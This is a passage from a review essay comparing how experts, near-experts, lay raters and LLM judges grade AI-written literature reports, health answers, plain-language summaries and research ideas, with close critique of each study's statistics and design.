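or 8.4 points, if all the pairs were independent. The observed difference is smaller than that. A 95% confidence interval runs from 24 points in favour of the near-experts to 9 points in favour of the deep experts.

The pairs also weren't independent, because each ranking of three reports yields three pairs. If a whole ranking carried only as much information as one pair, the standard error would be nearly 15 points. These data can't show whether a grader's depth of knowledge affects agreement with the judge, or rule out a large effect. A study would need about 620 independent pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.7 points. At Ai2's pace, that would take around 310 hours of grading per group.

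Even a clear difference between the two groups would be hard to attribute to the raters' knowledge. Unlike the near-experts, the deep experts graded answers to questions they had written themselves, and someone who writes a question usually has an answer in mind. The deep-expert round also added a fifth rater and replaced Elicit, which was unavailable, with a system called Falcon. The judge and the raters had disagreed most about Elicit, so removing it should, if anything, have raised agreement in that round.

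Only one person graded each report in these two rounds, so it is also unclear whether the deep experts would have agreed with each other. They may have matched the judge less often because they saw errors it missed, or because they were more particular about what they wanted.

A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence that depth of expertise matters. Hwang and colleagues showed the raters 151 passages where they and the judge disagreed about relevance, along with the judge's reasoning when available. Raters stood by their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time in either round. Otherwise, the near-experts were more likely to adopt the judge's verdict, while the deep experts were more likely to call the disagreement subjective. The contrast between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the passages as independent even though they came from at most five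 people.

### Matching the rater to the purpose

Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for assessing qualities that require detailed knowledge, and suggest that these experts write their own questions. They think near-experts may be more reliable for checking a judge meant to simulate general users, because specialists want things that those users don't.

The principle is sensible, but no lay raters took part, so the study provides no evidence that near-experts grade like general users. Someone with a PhD in computer science reading about a neighbouring topic still knows the vocabulary and can tell a survey from an experiment.

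Hwang and colleagues also recommend asking about each quality directly, and their evidence for this is stronger. Among near-experts, the judge's coverage score matched the rater's overall preference on only 25.0% of pairs but matched the rater's own grade for coverage on 58.3%. Testing the coverage score only against overall preferences would have made it look nearly useless. The raters also weighted the qualities differently. One rater's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether citations fully supported the claims.

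### Researchers' votes in SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected far more judgements by asking for much less work on each. A researcher types a question into a website, which finds up to 30 relevant passages from scientific papers. Two randomly chosen models each write an answer from those passages, and the researcher votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both bad". The first phase involved 102 researchers, mostly PhD and other graduate students, who had each published at least two papers and completed an hour of training. The project reports 20,832 votes in data up to January 2026.

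Zhao and colleagues checked 400 of the judgements in two ways. A second researcher with a closely related background gave the same verdict 82% of the time (weighted kappa 0.76). The original voters repeated their own verdict 94% of the time when they judged the same answers again at least two weeks later. The 12-point gap suggests that much of the disagreement between researchers comes from lasting differences in what they know or value, which more care would not remove.

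The 82% is far above the 55% in Ai2's study, but the tasks were very different. SciArena covered dozens of models that varied widely in strength, and only about 8% of its votes were ties, so raters had fewer chances to disagree about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

SciArena is also open to the wider research community, and three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 votes from those users. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

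LLM judges did not reproduce the researchers' choices well. The best one, OpenAI's o3, picked the same winner in 65.1% of 2,000 comparisons without ties, where guessing would give 50%. Training or prompting a judge with expert votes may help. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*LitReview Arena*, 2026) collected about 3,000 judgements of literature reviews from 105 researchers matched to topics. Ordinary LLM judges' ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with the researchers' ranking, compared with 0.79 for a judge calibrated on the researchers' votes.

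### Whether a vote measures correctness

A researcher can vote in SciArena without opening any of the cited papers. To reduce the influence of appearance, the project has the models write plain text and uses another model to make the formatting consistent. It also uses a statistical model to estimate how much length and citations affect the votes. A positive coefficient for a feature means voters tend to favour answers with more of it.

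| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena, a general-purpose site |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the answer | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict it | −0.154 | 0.27 |

Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. SciArena's researchers penalised irrelevant citations, so their votes partly reflect the quality of sourcing, but the effect is modest. One additional unit of supporting citations on the study's scale would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%.

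This doesn't show that the voters checked anything. Another model, o4-mini, decided which citations were supporting, and an answer with well-chosen citations may also be better in ways that a reader can see without checking them. About a third of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and many of the people asking presumably didn't know the answer. Both models also worked from the same passages, so their answers could contain the same mistake, which a vote between them can't penalise.

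Researchers may also reward the number of citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on ScienceArena, a separate platform, literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher preference scores. This may be partly fair, since a review with five citations has probably left out a lot.

In *LitReview Arena*, researchers strongly preferred human-written reviews, and AI systems won only 23.0% of the matches against them that had a clear winner. GPT-5.2, the best AI system overall, trailed the human reviews by 220 Elo points on overall usefulness. On how well citations supported the claims, it trailed by only 29 points, which means the human review would win about 54% of the time. GPT-5.2 may cite almost as well as people do, or the researchers may have been unable to tell the difference without reading the sources.

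People who do check the evidence find more problems. In a separate part of Ai2's study, 15 researchers compared 80 claims with excerpts from the cited papers. They agreed with the LLM judge 69% of the time about whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had rated the claim fully supported and the researcher had not.

Specialists may also prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) asked specialists to pick out the expert-written summary from a set that included AI-written ones, and 32 of 50 responses were correct. One specialist who recognised the expert's summary still thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dose ranges, though these are useful only if they are correct.

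### Scientists grading answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which scientists questioned an AI system about their own papers. Scientists should be the people best able to tell whether an AI system has described their work correctly.

In the first phase, two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a developer of language-processing systems then labelled the errors. Of the 49 labels, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15 and only the developer used 14. One answer about testing a microphone array left out the main early test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. The scientist labelled this as both a chronology error and a gap, while the developer noted only that crucial information was missing.

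The example shows that a scientist can identify an error more precisely, but the comparison doesn't measure how many errors the developer would have missed. The developer labelled the scientists' written comments, so the scientists had already pointed out the problems. In addition, some labels that only the scientists used were praise, such as "accurate".

The second phase reveals more about what deep experts overlook. Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each read answers to 12 questions about their own papers. Without guidance, all ten found places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one set out to check whether the full references in the answers were correct. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then gave them a list of 34 questions about possible errors, and eight of them found invented citation details, such as wrong author names or journals.

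The list always came second, so some of these discoveries may have resulted from the extra time spent with the answers. The system also used Mixtral 8x7B, a small model by current standards, and newer models probably invent fewer references. But the scientists' failure to check had little to do with the model. They knew the papers well enough to spot a wrong reference to their own work, but most did so only after someone told them to look. An evaluator who wants a deep expert's grade to cover citations should ask for that check, or give the job to someone cheaper who can look up each reference.

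## Health answers and plain-language summaries written for lay readers

Many AI-written health answers and summaries of medical studies are for people with no medical training, whereas literature reports are for researchers. Lay raters resemble these lay readers, so their ratings are most likely to be valid here, at least on clarity and usefulness. But people often don't notice when they have misunderstood a text, so an evaluator has to test raters' comprehension instead of asking whether they understood. Judging whether the text is accurate and safe requires a professional.

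Experts can't simply replace lay raters when judging clarity. In *Readability Controllable Biomedical Document Summarization* (2022), experts and laypeople rated the readability of technical and plain versions of human-written summaries. Laypeople saw a clear difference, while experts saw only a small one. Experts may not notice when a summary fails to explain a term like "nephritis" because they already know what it means.

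### Med-PaLM's two sets of questions

Google split the grading between clinicians and lay raters when it evaluated Med-PaLM, an early language model adapted for medicine. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), both groups graded answers to questions that ordinary people ask, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is. The nine clinicians, from the UK, the US and India, judged each answer on twelve points, including whether it agreed with the scientific consensus, how much harm it could do, how likely that harm was, and whether it left out anything important.

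The five lay raters, all in India, judged only how well each answer addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was, for example in letting the user draw a conclusion or see what to do next.

The lay raters answered only these two questions, neither of which measured accuracy. A confident wrong answer can also let a user draw a conclusion, so even a high helpfulness score needs to be read alongside the clinicians' grades. The lay raters were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess what the person asking wanted to know. Only one clinician graded each answer in the main evaluation, so the clinicians' grades don't show how much clinicians agree.

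*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Google kept separate physician and lay ratings for the next version of the model.

### Inaccurate medical answers that lay readers accepted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked lay readers whether medical answers were valid, a question Google had left to clinicians. Their study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later appeared in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

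The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. By their combined marks, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% low. The researchers then picked 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten of these 90 answers without knowing who had written them.

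| Lay readers' judgement | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Lay readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. The AI answers scored slightly higher in the table, but the differences are not statistically significant.

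One of the 150 questions shows why such mistakes are hard to spot. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This sounds careful, so a lay reader has little reason to doubt it.

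The readers had some ability to judge accuracy, since they rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If those rates held for all 150 AI answers, a reader's "valid" rating would raise the chance that an answer was accurate from 56% to only 58%. A "not valid" rating would raise the chance that it was inaccurate from 44% to 67%. Lay doubt was also more informative than lay approval in the replication studies, but here readers would have rejected only about 9% of the AI answers.

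Shekar and colleagues' accuracy labels are less reliable than an answer key. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "accurate" counted as low-accuracy, so that group can include answers that no physician called wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI system wrote the answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers, they gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, while six other physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference. Distrust of AI may therefore have lowered some of the ratings, so lay readers who didn't notice an answer's low accuracy may not always have missed a real error.

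The doctors' answers are also an odd basis for comparison, because nobody sorted them by accuracy. Some have typos and clipped sentences, and readers found them harder to understand. The doctors' low score may reflect quick typing on a website more than the quality of their medical advice.

The general result is still believable. In a separate experiment, readers guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but readers don't get better at judging answers just because the models improve. Someone who accepts nine answers in ten will be right more often as the answers improve, but will still accept most of the bad ones.

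### An LLM judge that agrees with lay users

How well an LLM judge agrees with human ratings can depend on who gave the ratings. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users per field chose the answer they preferred. GPT-4 also judged the answers, both with and without an instruction to act as an expert in the field.

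| Raters | Agreement with the ordinary judge | Agreement with the judge acting as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users, diet | 80% | 76% |
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 76% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |

The paper's abstract reports 68% agreement with dietitians and 64% with psychologists, but these figures are for the judge acting as an expert. They shouldn't be compared with the 80% agreement with lay users, which is for the ordinary judge. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%, in both cases more often than the ordinary judge agreed with them.

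The evidence is weaker than it looks. All eight percentages in the table are multiples of four, as they would be if each were a count out of 25 questions. If so, the lay users differ from the dietitians by four questions and from the psychologists by five, and the expert instruction changed one answer each time. Szymanski and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between lay users and professionals, which is hard to reconcile with so few questions. The gap goes the same way in both fields, though, so it may well be real.

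The written explanations suggest a reason for this. The judge often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the professionals wanted short answers that a client could absorb. One psychologist worried that a long list of symptoms could cause needless anxiety in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professionals also objected to answers they considered harmful, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems and repeated details from the answer instead.

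A judge can therefore pass a check against lay raters and still fail one against professionals. Suppose that in 100 pairs of answers, the one that reads better is safer in 70 pairs and less safe in the other 30. If the judge and the lay raters always choose the answer that reads better, they agree on all 100 pairs. A professional who always chooses the safer answer agrees with the judge on only 70, because the judge chooses the less safe answer in the other 30.

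Szymanski and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem, because developers tune models mostly on lay users' preferences between answers. They didn't test this, which would have required a judge tuned on professionals' preferences.

### Counsellors and lay raters on emotional support

The closest newer study found the opposite pattern. In Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, LLM judges agreed more with clinically trained raters than with lay ones. The study covers replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. Raters scored nine behaviours in three groups:

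- *Soothe*: comforting the person, for example by saying that their feelings make sense.
- *Reframe*: offering another way to see what happened.
- *Endorse*: agreeing with the person's own account, for example by treating a guess about a friend's motives as fact.

Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies. Ninety-four adults recruited online scored those replies and 30 more, with about three people scoring each reply. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, used the same nine-behaviour scheme.

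| Comparison | Statistic | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained rater with the other | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater with another | Intraclass correlation | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with trained average | Weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| LLM judges with trained average | Weighted kappa | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| LLM judges with lay average | Weighted kappa | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |

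Some of these coefficients are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, and others are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between the replies. The two statistics often give similar values on the same data, so a bigger problem is that some rows compare individuals and others compare averages, which contain less random error. On Endorse, the lay average agreed with the trained average (0.41) about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other (0.40). This doesn't make three lay raters as good as a counsellor, and the 0.40 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

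Chi and colleagues emphasise that lay raters missed endorsement. By majority vote, lay raters found 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both trained raters had marked, and they correctly left endorsement unmarked in 86% of the cases where it was absent. The corresponding figures were 86% and 59% for soothing, and 67% and 80% for reframing. The two rates add up to between 145% and 147% for all three groups of behaviours, so lay raters seem to have recognised endorsement about as well as the other behaviours, but to have been more reluctant to report it.

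GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less when told to reply as a close friend than when told to reply as a therapist, but lay raters gave the two versions almost the same overall score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The study didn't measure whether the extra endorsement does harm, so it's unclear whether the raters missed a problem, since a person who has been treated badly may need someone to agree with them.

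The study's judges scored defined behaviours instead of picking a favourite answer, so it isn't a direct replication of Szymanski and colleagues' work. The detailed scoring scheme may explain much of the judges' better agreement with trained raters. It resembles the rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers.

These results are only an analogy for scientific work. A rater can spot endorsement from the post and the reply alone, but a false claim about a drug can look exactly like a true one. Lay ratings also directly measure some of what matters in emotional support, which succeeds partly by making someone feel supported, whereas a reader's satisfaction has no bearing on whether a drug works.

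### Perceived and tested understanding

Many publishers now require a plain-language summary with a research paper, and AI systems can write one in seconds. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured both what lay readers thought of such summaries and what they learned from them. For each of 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a human-written summary, GPT-4 wrote six more with different instructions. The readers were 150 Mechanical Turk workers without medical training. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results, and rated five qualities such as simplicity and faithfulness.

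The AI and human summaries received similar ratings. The only significant difference was that one of the six AI versions scored lower for background information. The AI summaries also scored better on standard readability formulas. Yet people who had read the human-written summaries answered significantly more questions correctly, a difference that the ratings did not reveal.

Guo and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The human summaries were shorter, which may have made the main points easier to find. They would also have had an advantage if the questions were based on them and not on the abstracts. The result didn't extend to recall. When readers wrote down what they remembered, scores were slightly higher for some AI summaries, though not significantly. The paper's discussion wrongly says that recall favoured the human summaries.

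Ratings were somewhat related to understanding. When a rating was one standard deviation higher, accuracy on the questions was about 4 or 5 percentage points higher. Each summary had three questions, so this is roughly one more correct answer for every eight readers. Readers answered the questions before giving their ratings, which may explain part of the link, since struggling with the questions could have made a summary seem worse. Readers who called themselves experts on the topic got the fewest answers right and tended to spend less time on the task.

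A newer study, *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), had a better result for AI. Fifty lay people read summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. Each person first read three expert-written summaries. For three other reviews, they questioned a chatbot running GPT-5.2, which then wrote a summary tailored to their questions. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the chatbot, and ratings rose on all nine qualities.

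This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 writes better summaries than experts do, because readers in the AI condition had also discussed the review with a chatbot, and they always did that part second, when they had more practice. *ReLay* also compared readers with one another. Those who gave higher ratings did not score better on comprehension, with no correlation larger than 0.08 in either direction. With only 50 people, the true correlation could still be 0.3. Some people also give high marks to everything, which would hide a link. Guo and colleagues' analysis accounted for such habits, which may be why it found a weak link where *ReLay* found none.

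Average ratings therefore identified the condition with better comprehension in *ReLay* but not in Guo and colleagues' study. *Paper Plain* (2022), an intermediate case, tested a tool that adds plain-language explanations to medical papers. Readers had a better experience with it than with an ordinary PDF, but their comprehension was about the same, at 3.67 correct answers out of 7 compared with 3.50. An evaluator can't know in advance which of these patterns a new system will follow, so the evaluation has to include a comprehension test.

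Making a text plainer can also introduce errors. *FactPICO* (2024) found a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in AI summaries of medical studies. GPT-4 and Llama-2 added more false information than an older model, Alpaca. Chan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they personalised summaries using reader profiles. An automatic check could confirm 64% of the explanations that GPT-5.2 added to ordinary summaries, but only 51% of those it added when it had a list of facts about the reader. The unconfirmed explanations aren't necessarily false, because the check used only five short passages from the medical literature for each claim.

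Readers in the main experiment rated the chatbot's personalised summaries as more faithful than the expert-written ones (4.28 compared with 4.05), but these ratings measure how faithful the summaries seemed. A comprehension test with questions drawn from the original study can catch some errors, because readers misled by the summary will answer wrongly. It will miss false explanations on points the questions don't cover, so a professional still has to compare the summary with the study.

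## Research ideas rated by experts and then tested

Nobody yet knows whether a new research idea will work, so evaluators usually treat specialists' ratings as the measure of its quality. A few studies have tested those ratings by carrying out the ideas, searching for earlier work that resembles them, or asking the same specialists to rate the ideas again a few weeks later.

### A blind comparison of human and AI ideas

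Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared researchers' ideas with a language model's. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to word instructions to a language model, because such projects need little computing power. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing (NLP) each chose one of seven topics, such as coding or reducing bias, and wrote a proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote one on the same topic. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked these in a tournament that it judged.

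The people and the model wrote their proposals using the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so length may still have affected the ratings.

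The 79 reviewers had each published at least two papers, and they spent about half an hour on each idea. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility (6.61 against 6.34) and the AI ideas slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was significant.

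Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model's ideas were better than the researchers' best ideas.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% and 71.9% for submissions to two large AI conferences, where reviewers could read experimental results.

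### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and each spent about 100 hours on the project, including writing a four-page paper. A separate group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, graded the papers and code.

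| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four scores, while the human ideas lost at most 0.6, and this difference in losses was significant on all four. The human ideas also ended with higher scores on all four, but that lead was not significant when each idea counted once. It was significant on every score except novelty when each review counted separately, but the four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general.

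Luck probably explains part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas initially averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas started slightly below the human average of 5.1. New reviewers would therefore have tended to score the two groups closer together even if nobody had run an experiment. If the original differences within each group were pure luck, this would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the groups in how far effectiveness scores fell. Luck presumably explains less than that, so most of the gap remains.

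Si and colleagues considered whether the researchers who tested the ideas had made the AI ideas worse by changing them. The researchers made about three changes per idea for both AI and human ideas, all to experimental details. Some changes did hurt the AI ideas. One AI idea included having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's output, which reviewers of the proposal had found exciting. The researcher used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

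A more important cause seems to be that reviewers of the proposals had to imagine the results. One wrote that a proposal would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers could see that a method hardly beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had been compared only with weak methods. Reviewers rarely raised these points about the proposals. A proposal can also mention resources that don't exist. The researcher testing one AI idea had to drop part of the plan because it relied on ethical dilemmas from a nonexistent dataset.

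The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make a method less new. The later reviewers spent longer on each project, about 52 minutes, and could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, but both were also true for the human ideas, whose novelty score did not change. The AI proposals may have made familiar methods look new.

Within each group, reviewers' scores for the proposals were also poor predictors of which projects would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and 0.6 for human ideas, and noise in both sets of ratings would make any real link look weaker. Still, an evaluator would have had little reason to trust the proposal scores for choosing the most promising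 projects.

The final scores are only a partly independent check, because they are still reviewers' opinions and depend on how well someone carried out the idea. The researchers with AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on average than those with human ideas. But reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original plan, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may propose ideas that hold up better, but reviewers would still have to guess the results before anyone had run the experiments.

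### Copied methods that reviewers overlooked

Reviewers in the first study could search for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new. But a reviewer with half an hour can easily miss a paper that uses different terms. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied work and to look for the source.

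The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' program, four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources to ask whether they agreed.

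The source papers' authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where no author could be reached raises the figure to 36%. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One described a "resonance graph" for measuring how uncertain a language model is. This was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under a new name, and the other steps of the method matched that paper too. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in the original study had not noticed the overlap.

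The instruction to presume copying also produced false alarms. The published counts imply that the experts initially gave 24 documents a score of 4 or 5. Source authors responded about 18 of these and lowered six to a 3 or a 2, so a third of the checked accusations were not upheld. If the six unchecked accusations were equally reliable, about four would be right, and the plagiarism rate would be 32%. The source authors are not neutral either, since some may be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

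The study's biggest gap is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent existing methods, so the 24% figure doesn't show that AI systems copy more than people do. It is still evidence that reviewers can miss a close match when they score novelty in the ordinary way, even if they work in the field.

Language models are worse at detecting copied research ideas when they have to find the source paper first. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and tested whether language models could detect the copying. When given the source paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right about 89% of the time. When they had to find it through an academic search engine, their accuracy fell to 69% and 51%, respectively. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the 36 sources it was tested on.

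### Scientists judging ideas based on their own papers

Someone who has just written a paper on a question should know the relevant literature without searching for it. In the largest study of this kind, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked authors to rate AI ideas derived from their own recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine (*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*). A language model extracted each preprint's puzzle and background but left out the authors' hypotheses. Other models then proposed hypotheses, and each author received five. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

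Authors preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, with 1 as the highest similarity. They estimated that a hypothesis 0.1 closer to the author's own scored about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. When authors rated two hypotheses equally on these three qualities, they were slightly more willing to adopt the one more similar to their own.

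The preprint authors rated hypotheses similar to their own as more likely to be true, easier to test and less new. This could be bias, but it could also come from knowledge. Each author had already tested their own hypothesis in the preprint, so they knew it could be tested. They also often had data supporting it, since published papers mostly report positive results. A similar hypothesis would therefore tend to fit all three ratings.

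Scientists' own interests affect their willingness to adopt an idea more than their ratings of its quality. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas than less cited ones, although they did not rate the ideas' quality lower. A senior scientist may have no room in their research programme for a good idea from elsewhere. Willingness to adopt is therefore useful for judging whether scientists will use a tool, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the tool's ideas.

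An author is probably the best available judge of whether a hypothesis about their own topic is new and testable. They may be less reliable on whether it is true, since an author who has spent years on one explanation may underrate a rival one, and nobody tested the 25,139 hypotheses. Bao and colleagues treat the authors' ratings as the ground truth, but the execution study gives reason to doubt that even well-informed ratings predict results.

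Raters also value different qualities depending on the question they are asked. When authors decided whether to adopt an idea, its probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty or its feasibility. In Si and colleagues' first study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and expected effectiveness (0.64), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The studies covered different fields and used different statistics, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. But people who imagine reviewing an idea for a conference may well value novelty more than people who would have to spend a year working on it.

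Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals close to their own expertise, which looks like the opposite of Bao and colleagues' finding. Both results can be true, because working in the same area as a proposal is different from agreeing with its hypothesis, and a specialist can see more weaknesses. The raters in Bao and colleagues' study also gave similar ideas lower scores for novelty, so an evaluation based mainly on novelty would have penalised the ideas closest to the rater's work. To separate criticism based on knowledge from rivalry or loyalty, an evaluator would need to know how the ideas turned out.

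### The same researcher and the same idea, three weeks later

Raters may disagree because their knowledge or tastes differ, but a researcher can also disagree with their own earlier rating. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI ideas and one human idea from a recent paper close to their field. After a median of 23 days, the researchers rated the same human idea again, along with six AI ideas, of which on average nearly three had also been in the first set. Nobody had told them that the human idea would be repeated.

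Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. This is compatible with no average change, so despite the paper's title, it is weak evidence that standards drift in one direction.

The better-supported finding is that one person's rating is very noisy. The intraclass correlation between researchers' first and second ratings of the same idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a researcher's score must change by about 4.4 points before one can be confident that their opinion has changed. Even 0.59 may overstate how reliably researchers tell good ideas from bad ones. Each researcher re-rated a different idea, so some of the consistency may come from lenient raters remaining lenient.

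The researchers were more consistent about what they valued. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight originality, clarity and six other qualities had in the overall score, and found no significant change in the weights. But asking about each quality separately doesn't remove the noise. Agreement between the first and second ratings (weighted kappa) was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. Some of the change in the clarity ratings may be real, since a text is often easier to follow the second time.

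This noise makes it difficult to tell whether an AI system has improved. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. But the unchanged human idea's score rose by more, and subtracting that rise turned the gain into a loss of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was temporary. Their confidence interval for the corrected change, from −0.77 to 0.45, includes both a real gain of 0.29 and no gain. Repeating several ideas per person would make the correction more precise but the survey longer.

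### Whether language models can judge novelty

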